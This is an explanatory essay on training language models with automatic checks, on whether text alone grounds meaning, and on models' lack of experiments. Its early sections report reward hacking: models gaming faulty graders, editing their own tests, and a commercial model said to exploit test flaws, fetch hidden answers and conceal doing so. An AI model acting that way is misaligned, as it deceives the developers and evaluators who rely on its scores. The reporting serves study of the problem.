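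A valid proof can also have false assumptions. Suppose a proof assumes that air pressure is the same at every height and that the boiling point of water depends only on pressure. A proof checker would accept the conclusion that water boils at the same temperature on a mountain as at sea level. Someone has to measure the pressure at different heights to discover that the first assumption is false.

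Checks also reject some correct answers. A program that compares text may mark "0.5" wrong if the answer key has "1/2". In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5 per cent were correct, and most of these had been rejected because their wording, format or notation differed from the key.

### Errors that a model can exploit

How much a faulty check harms training depends on whether the model can learn to trigger the fault. Suppose a program wrongly accepts a share a of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share b of right ones, at random. A right answer then scores 1 − b on average and a wrong one scores a, so right answers are ahead by

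(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

As long as right answers receive higher marks on average than wrong ones, training still favours them, though more slowly. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the marks were reversed for 40 per cent of the questions, which reduced the average lead of right answers to 0.2. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 5 to 72 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 76 per cent when all the marks were correct. Other models were much less robust, and a Llama model's performance collapsed when 30 per cent of the marks were reversed.

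Errors in a check can do more damage when they follow a pattern. When researchers made a check accept any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to include the word, and only 0.6 per cent of its answers were correct, compared with 85.6 per cent under an accurate check. In another experiment, an AI judge tended to approve responses that began as if reasoning would follow. By the end of training, 94 per cent of the model's outputs consisted only of the words "Thought Process:".

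A model with access to its tests can also change them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which two of eight models learned to do this during reinforcement learning, with cheating peaking at 80 to 90 per cent of attempts. The other six did not learn to cheat, so access alone was not enough. In one set of tasks that required software tools, better protection of the grading programs cut exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without lowering the rate of real success.

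Recent commercial models also exploit checks. In June 2026, the non-profit research group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up (METR, 2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited flaws in the testing software, obtained answers that were meant to be hidden, and tried to conceal what it had done.

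The estimated task length depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts, as R&D World reports:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length (hours) |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 |
| Left out | 71 |
| Counted as success | More than 270 |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest counts every task on which the model cheated as a failure, though it might have solved some of them honestly. The highest counts finding a loophole as doing the work. The middle figure leaves out the cheating, which removed the data for several of the longest tasks, so its confidence interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. The result shows that automatic checks can become a poor measure of ability even in programming, where they are supposed to be most reliable. METR tested a finished model and did not study how it learned to cheat, so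 we can't tell from this result whether training on such checks was the cause.

### Checking claims against documents

A program can check factual answers, most of which have no unit tests, by comparing them with documents. Typically, one language model divides an answer into separate claims, a search retrieves relevant passages, and another model judges whether those passages support each claim. The share of supported claims can then serve as a reward.

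In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues used Wikipedia instead of human raters to decide which of two answers was more accurate, and trained models with 7 billion parameters on these comparisons. Compared with the chat version of Llama 2, their method reduced the rate of factual errors by 58 per cent in biographies and by 40 per cent in answers to medical questions.

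If the reward is the share of claims that are supported, a model can score well by making only a few safe claims. An answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 75 per cent, while an answer with a single supported claim and nothing else scores 100. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained this way gave less detailed or less relevant answers. The researchers therefore also rewarded detail and relevance. On average across six tests, the share of false or unsupported claims then fell by 23 percentage points, and answers became 23 per cent more detailed.

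A stricter method gives an answer a point only if checking it against documents finds no errors. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that this reduced the rate of made-up claims in long answers by 39 per cent. On PopQA, a test of short factual questions, the model gave 44 per cent fewer wrong answers because it learned to say "I don't know" more often when it didn't know the answer. The usual right-or-wrong marking discourages models from saying this.

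All of these rewards depend on which documents the search finds and what they contain. If a source is wrong, a model can earn a reward for repeating the mistake. A true claim that nobody has written down counts as unsupported, which makes the method least useful for new discoveries. Even an accurate source can mislead if it leaves out a condition. If every retrieved page gives the boiling point of water as 100 °C without mentioning altitude, the check could reward a model for giving that figure to the user on the mountain and penalise it for giving the 90 °C that a thermometer in his kettle would show.

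## Can a model learn about the world from text alone?

Checking an answer against documents compares text with other text, and so does pretraining. A model trained only on text has no direct observations of boiling water or mountains, but it can still state that water boils at about 90 °C at 3,000 metres and explain why. Researchers disagree about how much of this ability is knowledge of the world and how much is knowledge of how people write about it.

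The disagreement is partly about grounding, the connection between words and the things they are about. When a model writes "water", the word may refer to water independently of any reader, or only because a reader interprets it that way. The rest of the disagreement is about whether a model can learn a world model from text, meaning an internal representation it can use to predict what happens in the situation described. Researchers can look for a world model inside a network, but grounding is harder to test because it depends on what it takes for anything to have a meaning.

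### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them stand for. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He had in mind older AI programs that followed written rules, such as SHRDLU, which moved virtual blocks on command. SHRDLU's programmer had fixed by hand what "red" and "block" stood for. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that language models face the same difficulty, although they process lists of numbers (vectors) instead of symbols.

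Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version for language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. The argument runs roughly as follows:

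1. The octopus has access only to the form of the messages, that is, to the signals and the patterns they make.
2. What a message means depends on how its form relates to something outside language. (Bender and Koller have in mind what the speaker intends to communicate, such as a thought about coconuts.)
3. Patterns among the signals do not determine that relation.
4. So the octopus can't learn what the messages mean, however well it learns their patterns.
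5. A language model trained only on text is in the same position as the octopus.
6. So it can't learn what its words mean either.

A map shows why someone might accept that patterns don't determine meaning. Suppose the octopus worked out from the messages how far apart six places on an island are. It could draw a map with the right shape, but it couldn't work out from the distances alone which way was north or whether the map was a mirror image. It couldn't even work out that the dots were places, since six shades of colour might differ from one another by the same amounts.

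Bender and Koller also predicted that the islanders would detect the octopus. If an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, or how to fight off a bear with two sticks, the octopus could not give a useful answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models now often give plausible answers to such questions. They therefore consider a more capable octopus that the islanders never detect, and ask whether its messages mean anything. This version includes no prediction about behaviour, so even good answers from a chatbot could not refute it.

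### Text as a record of the world

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, replied that the octopus has read too little. They imagine it tapping the transatlantic internet cable for 20 years instead. An octopus that had read everything people wrote online about bears and sticks might well be able to give advice about them. People record facts and experiences in language, so learning from language is a way of learning about the world.

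They also argue that whatever a speaker means must leave some trace in the words, or nobody could communicate. A learner can pick up those traces. If people write differently about cooking in the mountains because pasta takes longer there, a model can learn the difference from their writing.

Sahlgren and Carlsson mainly object that critics treat understanding as one thing. Someone may understand the word "door" by using it correctly in sentences, by pointing at a door, or by opening one when a person carrying heavy boxes shouts "Door!" They claim only the first kind of understanding for a model trained on text. They accept that such a model could not recognise a bear or act on an instruction, and that it remains "constrained to a purely textual reality".

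The two sides therefore agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that the model receives only form, and that form alone won't enable it to pick out a bear. Sahlgren and Carlsson deny that meaning is always a link to something outside language, because they also count mastery of how people use a word as a kind of meaning. Whether that counts as meaning is partly a matter of definition. Experiments can address the remaining question of how much of the world's structure a learner can recover from text.

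*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect limits on what a model can learn from text. It describes text as a lossy record, because different situations can produce the same sentence and one situation can produce many. "The water is boiling" can be true at 90 °C on a mountain or 100 °C on the coast, and a thousand more copies of the sentence would not reveal the temperature. The researchers infer that more data may never fully remove the ambiguity. But a sentence that gives both the altitude and the thermometer reading might, so how much ambiguity remains depends on what people have written down.

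### A board reconstructed from its moves

The board game Othello allows a clean test because researchers know exactly what the text describes. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over the opposing discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on millions of games generated by a program that chose legal moves at random. They gave the model each game as a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C4", without the rules or any description of the board.

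After training, the model's top-ranked move was illegal only about once in 10,000 attempts. To check that the model had not just memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any game that began with it. That version still played almost no illegal moves in games with that opening.

Whether a move is legal depends on the positions of the discs, so the model might have been tracking the board. The researchers tested this by training probes, or small classifiers, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or nothing. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time. Probes trained on a model with random parameters were wrong about a quarter of the time, so the probes alone could not account for the low error rate.

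A model might contain information that it never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal activity partway through its calculation, until the probe read a disc as having the opposite colour, and then let the model finish. If the model relied on this internal board, it should now suggest moves that were legal on the altered one. Its suggestions contained an average of 2.68 errors, judged by the altered board, without the change and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well for arrangements of discs that no legal game could produce, which the model could not have seen in training.

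Neel Nanda later found a simpler description of what the model had learned. The first probes had to be fairly complicated because they were meant to detect black and white discs. A weighted sum of the model's activity was enough to detect which discs belonged to the player about to move and which belonged to the opponent. Those categories are more useful for predicting the next move, since the same rule then applies to both players. A model can evidently track something real using different categories from the people studying it.

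Othello-GPT is strong evidence that learning to predict text can produce a world model. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the list of moves in an Othello game determines the position of every disc. Few written accounts of real places or events are as complete.

### Places, dates and colours

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for something similar in models trained on ordinary text. They gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the predictions accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in the positions of places around the world, but only about 36 per cent for places within New York City. The probes could also estimate when historical figures had died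 and when books, films and songs had appeared.

This is weaker evidence than the Othello result. The researchers mainly showed that the information was present and did less to establish how the models use it. Some of the probes' accuracy also came from their own training. When the researchers left a whole country or state out of a probe's training data, the probe placed that region's towns less accurately.

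Coelho Mollo and Millière review related experiments. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 a few examples of colour names paired with the numbers that computers use for those colours, and it could then give suitable numbers for names it had not been shown. It could also learn directions such as "left" and "north" in a grid drawn with text characters, even when the researchers had rotated the grid so that remembering how people usually use "left" would not help. Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2023) compared 12 models trained on text with 14 trained on images and found that a simple linear formula could translate between their internal representations.

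These results weaken the octopus argument in practice, though they don't contradict its claim that patterns alone don't determine how words relate to the world. In the map example, the octopus knows the distances between six places but can't tell which way up the map should go. If someone gives it the true positions of three places that don't lie in a straight line, it can orient the map and work out the other three. Likewise, a model that has learned the structure of colours from text may need only a few examples to connect all its colour words to something outside language.

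### Good predictions from a wrong map

A model can also predict well without having learned the right structure. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for journeys through New York (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). The models almost always suggested a legal turn, so by this measure they had learned the street layout.

The researchers then applied a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same junction and have the same destination, a model with a correct map should accept the same directions after both. If they lead to different junctions, it should accept some directions after one but not the other. The models often failed this test. When the researchers drew the street map that best fitted one model's directions, it included streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets.

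The errors mattered when the model was forced off its expected route. For a model trained on shortest routes, the researchers replaced 1 per cent of its turns with a different legal turn, and the share of journeys it completed correctly fell from nearly 100 per cent to about two thirds. If a journey takes 40 turns, the chance of at least one such detour is 1 − 0.99^40, or 33 per cent. A fall of that size therefore suggests that the model hardly ever recovered after a detour.

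Models trained on random journeys handled detours much better, although they had also received far more data. In the same tests on Othello, a model trained on random games had a largely consistent picture of the board, while one trained on championship games did not. Skilled players and sensible drivers explore only a small part of what is possible, so a record of what they do may leave much of the world's structure untested. The same may be true of text, since most of what people write also records sensible behaviour.

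In a 2025 paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The formulas that fitted the model's answers looked nothing like Newton's law and changed from one set of solar systems to another.

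The model had learned regularities that predict orbits but don't carry over to forces, much as Johannes Kepler could predict orbits before Newton explained them. This is consistent with the original Othello findings, because predicting the next move in that case required the discs' positions. However, when Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models to output the whole board, some of the boards had discs of the wrong colour but still allowed the correct next moves. Training on prediction seems to teach a model the distinctions that affect its predictions, and the model can ignore the rest without penalty.

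Alaswad and colleagues report a larger gap in a new strategy game called FLUX, which they defined entirely in written rules. Commercial language models that played by reading text won about 11 per cent of the time, while small agents that practised in a simulator won about 79 per cent. But the researchers built the simulator from the same rules, so the text contained everything needed for a correct world model. The language models also lacked the agents' practice. The gap is therefore better evidence of how well a model can keep track of a long game than of what is missing from text.

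### What images add

*Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (Lee and Lim, 2024) tried to show what a model misses if it can't see or hear. Its H-Test includes questions such as whether a word rhymes with another, reads the same backwards or is in capital letters. Some of the strongest commercial models of the time scored close to 50 per cent, about what guessing would produce, and Llama 2 did no better with 70 billion parameters than with 13 billion. Those models are now several generations old. The test is also flawed as evidence about the senses, because language models receive text as tokens and may not have access to a word's individual letters. Nor does recognising a palindrome require sight, since people who read by touch can do it.

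Many current models also train on images, as GPT-4 did in 2023. The octopus argument in its original form doesn't apply to them because they receive more than text, and their successes can't show what text alone would have taught. A photograph of a kettle on a mountain stove contains details that no caption mentions, but it doesn't show the water's temperature unless it includes a thermometer.

Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that training on images solves the problem of grounding. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lifetimes, and a model trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Such a model would have far more information about the world than one trained on text. But it would still be predicting its data, as a language model does, and the connections between words and images in its internal states would not explain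 what makes either of them about the world. They apply the same reasoning to CLIP, an early model that learned to match pictures with their captions.

Giving a language model a body does not necessarily help either. In a system called SayCan, a language model divided a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, which a robot then carried out, but the robot's success or failure never changed the language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with an agent that Hill and colleagues trained in a virtual room in 2020. The agent learned that an unfamiliar object was called a "dax", and training then rewarded it for picking up the right object when told to, so what happened in the room shaped what it learned about the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière later wrote on the Brains Blog that newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics are more like Hill's agent, because their training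 connects seeing and acting with success.

### Can feedback supply grounding?

Coelho Mollo and Millière require a history in which the world has affected which internal states survived. They draw on theories of how nerve cells and other natural things come to represent anything. According to these theories, an internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing, as smoke does about fire, and if evolution or learning kept it because it carried that information. For example, evolution favoured certain brain cells because they respond to edges in what a person sees. Detecting edges is therefore their job, so unlike smoke, they can make a mistake, by responding when there is no edge.

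Language models can meet the first condition indirectly. The world affects people, people write about it, and the models learn from what they write. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with how people learn about enriched uranium. Most have never been near any, but they can think and talk about it because they learned about it from others, who may have learned about it the same way.

The condition about selection is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether or not the text is true. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) makes the same point. Human feedback matters to the argument because raters are supposed to reward truthful answers, and whether an answer is truthful depends on how things are. If an internal state helps the model answer correctly, and training keeps it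 for that reason, the state has acquired the function of tracking that part of the world. The researchers suggest more tentatively that pretraining may be enough in narrow cases such as Othello, where predicting the next move requires keeping track of the board. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), maintains that language models can satisfy both conditions without images or bodies.

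This is a claim about meaning, which is different from truth and accuracy. A statement has meaning if it is about something, so that the world could make it right or wrong. It is true if the world is as it describes. Accuracy is how often a source's statements are true. The user who says that water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain is making a meaningful but false statement. A machine that prints random words may print a true sentence about boiling points without meaning anything by it. A table of boiling points can be accurate, but its numbers are about water only because of the people who measured, printed and read them.

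Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a grounded model could be wrong most of the time. A rabbit that runs from ten shadows for every hawk is usually mistaken, but its alarm still represents a predator. For the same reason, a model's flattery and invented facts don't refute their argument. Grounding wouldn't give the user on the mountain any reason to trust the model's answer, either. Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that grounding by itself amounts to understanding. In response, *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding.

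A more serious problem is that raters reward what they believe to be true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that fine-tuning therefore directs a model's representations towards human beliefs instead of the world. A state that tracks what people believe the boiling point to be earns at least as much reward as one that tracks the boiling point itself, as the human simulator did in the example of the diamond in the vault.

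Philosophers have long argued over a similar case in biology. A frog strikes at flies but also at small pellets that move like them, so its detector might represent flies or just small dark moving things. One reply is that it represents flies, because only flies fed the frog's ancestors and so only flies explain why the detector survived. This argument is weaker for models trained on human feedback, because the training reinforces whatever raters approve, and they can approve a convincing mistake as easily as a fact.

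Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that a language model's connection to the world is second-hand and comes from its raters. A frog that misjudges flies goes hungry, whereas a model only gets a lower score from someone who has dealt with the world on its behalf. He also holds that a child knows cats by seeing and touching them before she learns the word, and that no amount of text can replace this. The comparison with uranium doesn't fully answer him, because people who learn about uranium from others can relate it to metals and rocks they have handled, while a language model depends on other people for everything. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede in their post that this is a substantial difference. But Cojocariu's requirement of lived experience rules out every language model from the start, so it can't help anyone decide which kinds of training bring a model closer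 to the world.

There is also reason to doubt that ordinary ratings have done the selecting that the argument requires. InstructGPT's labelers were told to put helpfulness before truthfulness, and Du and colleagues found that post-training barely changed where models store facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that selection may preserve a useful state without having created it, as evolution preserves eyes. But a state can also survive because nothing in the training acted on it. Testing which explanation is right would require training a model on ratings that ignored truth altogether and seeing whether its stored facts decayed.

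Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the Brains Blog post, objected that the theory would also apply to a thermostat's controller, whose settings an engineer keeps because they guide it successfully. A defender could accept this, since the theory is meant to cover very simple representations and is not a theory of minds. But then grounding is easy to achieve, and the more useful question about a language model is which parts of the world its training has encouraged it to track.

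The source of the marks matters here. Bender and Koller's second example was a model trained on a vast number of Java programs without their inputs or outputs. They argued that it could not learn what the programs do. A unit test supplies the missing information by running the code, and an answer key based on thermometer readings supplies it for boiling points. Marks from these sources can favour a state that tracks the world over one that tracks the raters' opinion, even when every rater is wrong.

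## Do language models lack the experiments that science relies on?

Scientists look for evidence that could prove people wrong, often by experiment. A thermometer reading, for example, can show that an answer is wrong even if everyone who rated it approved. Some researchers argue that language models trained on text and ratings have no equivalent way to test beliefs. If so, a model can pass on what people believe but can't find out whether they are right.

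### What an experiment supplies

Suppose someone predicts that water will boil at about 90 °C at 3,000 metres. She carries a kettle up a mountain, boils water and reads the thermometer. Her prediction can fail, since a reading of 110 °C would count against it. She has also intervened, which means changing something on purpose to see what follows. Her hopes don't affect the thermometer's reading.

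Some sciences manage without interventions. Astronomers can't move the planets, but they can predict an eclipse and see whether it happens. Interventions matter most when the people who receive a treatment differ in some other way from those who don't.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients have the same illness. Half have a mild form, from which 90 per cent recover, and half have a severe form, from which 30 per cent recover. A useless drug is on sale, and 80 per cent of the mild patients take it, but only 20 per cent of the severe patients do, perhaps because many are too ill to reach a pharmacy. The table compares these patients with another 1,000 whom a researcher randomly assigns to take the drug or not.

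| Group | Mild patients who recovered | Severe patients who recovered | All who recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug | 360 of 400 | 30 of 100 | 390 of 500 (78%) |
| Chose no drug | 90 of 100 | 120 of 400 | 210 of 500 (42%) |
| Given the drug by lot | 225 of 250 | 75 of 250 | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Given no drug by lot | 225 of 250 | 75 of 250 | 300 of 500 (60%) |

If the patients' records leave out how ill they were, the drug seems to almost double the chance of recovery. More records would only make this false impression look more certain. Assigning the drug at random shows that it has no effect.

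The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference:

P(recovery | drug) = 0.78

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.60

The chance of recovery among people seen to take a drug can differ from the chance of recovery if someone makes a patient take it. Alaswad and colleagues call this the difference between seeing and doing, and argue that language models learn mainly from seeing because their training text is fixed in advance.

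If the records included severity, a researcher who knew it mattered could compare only the mild patients in each group and find the same 90 per cent in both, without an experiment. But drawing lots also balances causes nobody has thought of, apart from chance differences. With 500 patients in each group, chance typically produces a gap of about 3 percentage points, far less than the 36 points in the records.

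A language model pretrained on those records would learn to continue "The patient took the drug and" with a recovery 78 per cent of the time. This would be the best possible prediction of the text, and perfectly calibrated, but it would mislead a patient who asked whether to take the drug.

### Predicting what people write

*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (Norelli, 2023), a doctoral thesis on what a machine would need to do science, attributes the problem to how language models write. A scientist or journalist often thinks of a sentence that would suit the story but drops it because it isn't true. According to Norelli, a language model keeps the sentence because it lacks the signal that prompts a writer to drop it.

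Since then, developers have trained models to reason before they answer, and these models abandon some of their drafts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, learned to recheck its work and try other approaches. But a model that rechecks an answer without outside help can compare the answer only with other things it has learned. If all of those come from the patients' records, the claim that the drug works will pass the check.

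Norelli also objects that training accepts every text alike. A scientist who gets a surprising reading checks the instrument before she changes her theory, but in pretraining, surprising text changes the model most. With the usual training objective, the push towards the token that came next is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token given a probability of 1 per cent therefore gets 99 times the push of one given 99 per cent.

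Repetition offsets this. Suppose 99 pages give the right boiling point, one gives a wrong one, and the model can't tell the pages apart. If the model gives the right figure a probability p, the 99 pages push it toward that figure with a total strength of 99 × (1 − p), and the other page pushes it away with strength p. The pushes balance when p is 0.99, so one false page does little damage. By the same arithmetic, 99 false pages would overwhelm a single true one, even if only the writer of the true page had measured the boiling point.

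A language model can learn to distinguish pages that differ in recognisable ways. For example, it can learn that medical journals and online forums describe a drug differently, because knowing the source helps it predict the text. But pretraining gives it no comparable reason to learn which source is right.

The psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, draw a similar contrast between passing on what others think and finding out about the world. Both are useful, but they can conflict. Children who watch an adult do a complicated task sometimes copy every step, even those that plainly have no effect. This preserves skills that nobody fully understands, but also useless steps. Yiu and colleagues regard language models as a technology for passing on culture, like print or libraries, and argue that nothing in the models' training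 is designed to seek the truth. They suggest that human feedback may be another way of passing on culture.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, said in Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He also said that the models have no "ground truth", meaning that nothing in their training makes one thing the right thing to say. Patel objected that a model in pretraining does predict the next token, see the actual one and adjust. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model itself should say, not how the world responds to what the model does.

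Patel is right that pretraining includes a prediction that can fail and a result that the model doesn't control. But the model never intervenes in the world, and the result is always text. How much that text reveals about the world depends on where it came from. The next number in a weather station's log is a measurement, so a model that predicts it well has learned something about the weather. The next sentence in a forum post about the drug may only be an opinion. So Sutton's claim is too sweeping for some texts, but pretraining scores both predictions the same way.

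### What the tests of 2023 found

Both Norelli and Yiu and colleagues backed their arguments with tests that are now mainly of historical interest. Each question in Norelli's test described two rows of coloured shapes, and the model had to choose which of five statements fitted both rows. GPT-3 (2020) and Google's PaLM (2022), which are now several generations old, did no better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. People averaged only about 37 per cent, though the best got everything right. Each question contained all the information needed to answer it, so the models' failure points to weak reasoning about a described scene, not to a lack of experiments.

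Yiu and colleagues tested whether models could find a new use for a familiar object. In one example, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can use a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The teapot is the right choice because they can trace its round base. For comparison, the researchers also asked which object goes best with a compass, where the expected answer is the ruler. They tested 42 children aged 3 to 7, 30 adults and several models.

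| Who answered | Chose the associated object (%) | Chose the object that would work (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88 | 85 |
| Adults | 85 | 96 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 76 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73 | 59 |
| text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model | 60 | 9 |

The models were better at association than at finding new uses, as the researchers had predicted. But the gap between OpenAI's models was much larger than the gap between GPT-4 and the children, although none of these models had ever handled physical objects. This makes it hard to attribute the failures to a fixed limit on what a model can learn without experiments. GPT-4 had also trained on images and received human feedback, and the researchers couldn't tell which had helped. The children didn't experiment during the test either. They chose from animations, though they may have drawn on years of earlier play.

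In another test, children as young as four experimented by placing blocks on a machine until they worked out the rule for which ones made it light up. Some versions of the machine required a combination of blocks. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to ChatGPT, PaLM and Google's LaMDA, but the models failed to infer the rule.

The models had received the results of the children's interventions but could not draw the right conclusion from them. Two reinforcement learning programs, which learn by acting, also performed far worse than the children despite much more practice, so experience was evidently not enough by itself.

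If a newer model passed the block test, that would prove little, because descriptions of the test are now in the training text. In 2023, some models' answers already cited the researchers' own papers. The 2026 results from the strategy game FLUX don't settle the question either, because the language models were given written rules and didn't have to discover them.

### Reading about other people's experiments

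Language models do train on reports of many of the millions of experiments that people have written up. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that data from an experiment are still experimental data for someone who only reads the paper. If a report states that a researcher assigned a drug at random and that 60 per cent of each group recovered, a reader learns the result of an intervention without treating anyone.

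Pearl has argued that a system which only optimises some property of its data, with no reference to the world outside, can learn associations but not causes. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations in the text may supply that reference. They trained agents to imitate an expert that picked up objects in a virtual room. The object that earned the reward always stood out in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards couldn't show which of these mattered. The agents also learned to predict written explanations, which mentioned only shape for some agents and only texture for others. In the test, one object stood out in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents chose by the property their explanations had mentioned.

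The explanations helped the agents distinguish causes that they could not tell apart from observations alone. Similarly, the sentence "Most of them recovered because their illness was mild" would help a reader of the patients' records. But the agents followed whichever explanation they were given. A model could learn just as readily from "They recovered because of the drug", which many people who had seen only the records would write.

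Text can give a language model the results of experiments that people have already run, as long as the model gives a trial more weight than many anecdotes. When nobody has run the trial, the model might combine several reports to predict whether a new drug will work, as a pharmacologist would, but someone would still have to test the prediction. Norelli borrows a comparison from the journalist Timothy B. Lee, in which a physics student improves steadily by reading more textbooks until she begins a doctorate and finds that none of them contains the next answer.

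### Learning how to experiment

A language model can't read the result of a future experiment, but it might learn how to carry out that experiment from past ones. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to becoming a scientist by reading a textbook.

One experiment used an artificial system of five quantities, A to E, some of which affected others. The connections changed in every episode. An expert program set each quantity in turn and measured the rest, then used the results to make one of the quantities as large as possible. The learner trained only by imitating records of the expert, taking no actions of its own. None of those records came from a system in which D affected E, even indirectly.

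In the test, the learner could act, and D was now a main influence on E. The learner had to discover this by changing D, then use it to raise E. It earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched shortcuts, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or following correlations. In another version with ten quantities, a cue marked the five that mattered. The learner tested each of those five once and ignored the others, even for sets of five it had never seen together.

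The researchers then tried Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. They described objects in words and let the model choose which one to alter and how, to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. The four worked examples in the prompt covered only two of these three possibilities. Chinchilla could discover the third, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had also picked examples that worked well.

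These results are good evidence against the claim that a model trained only on text can't learn to experiment. They also support part of that claim, because the learner had to intervene in each new system to find out how it worked, and follow-up tests confirmed that watching the quantities change was not enough. For the drug, a model might learn from text that it should choose at random which patients receive it, but someone would still have to treat them.

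The artificial systems were tiny, and the learner knew in advance everything it could change, whereas a medical researcher has to decide which of countless differences between patients might matter. The records also showed an expert choosing the right experiments every time, but published science includes many bad ones. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also learn by acting to develop more reliable strategies than models that learn only passively.

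Experiments that take place while someone is using the model are also limited, because the result can guide the rest of that conversation but doesn't change the model's parameters unless the developer trains on it. Sutton thinks the ability to keep learning is essential, and complains that a language model will not change if something unexpected happens. Patel answered that a model can change its approach within a single response, for example by correcting a wrong method partway through a maths problem. Patel is right that models can adapt in this way during a conversation, but Sutton is right that they don't keep learning from it afterwards without further training.

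### Most human knowledge is second-hand too

Most people know about drug trials, enriched uranium and the boiling point of water on a mountain only from others. If second-hand knowledge counts as knowledge for people, it seems unfair to dismiss it in a model.

Patel put a version of this argument to Sutton, using an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody could work out alone how to live by hunting seals in the Arctic, from making the bait to finding the animal and preparing the meat safely. Each generation has to copy its elders, perhaps with small improvements. Sutton accepted this account but called such learning a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He thought that understanding a squirrel would get us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

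Children also accept claims uncritically. Yiu and colleagues cite evidence that they begin by believing what others tell them about the world, and revise a belief only when other evidence directly contradicts it. But a child who has heard that a stove is cold can test the claim by touching it, whereas a model in pretraining can encounter contrary evidence only if someone has written it down.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that a system trained on the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People got beyond such explanations by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles to fit the results. Silver and Sutton say a system that can't do the same will become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

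The same would be true of a person who had only read what people wrote 5,000 years ago. So the example shows that a community needs some members who test what the others pass on, not that a language model differs from someone who learns everything from books. Testimony is a good substitute for doing an experiment oneself when somebody earlier in the chain has done it. A model could be very useful to such a community without testing anything, as a library is, but it couldn't take over the testing.

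### Running code and using tools

Many language models can now act as well as write. Silver and Sutton observe that coding ability increasingly depends on training in which a model runs its code and receives the results. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where language models learn to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel.

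A language model that runs code can do experiments. It writes a program that it expects to work, runs it, and may get an error message instead. Models can also generate far more of this experience than people could ever write down. AlphaProof, which earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and produced 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

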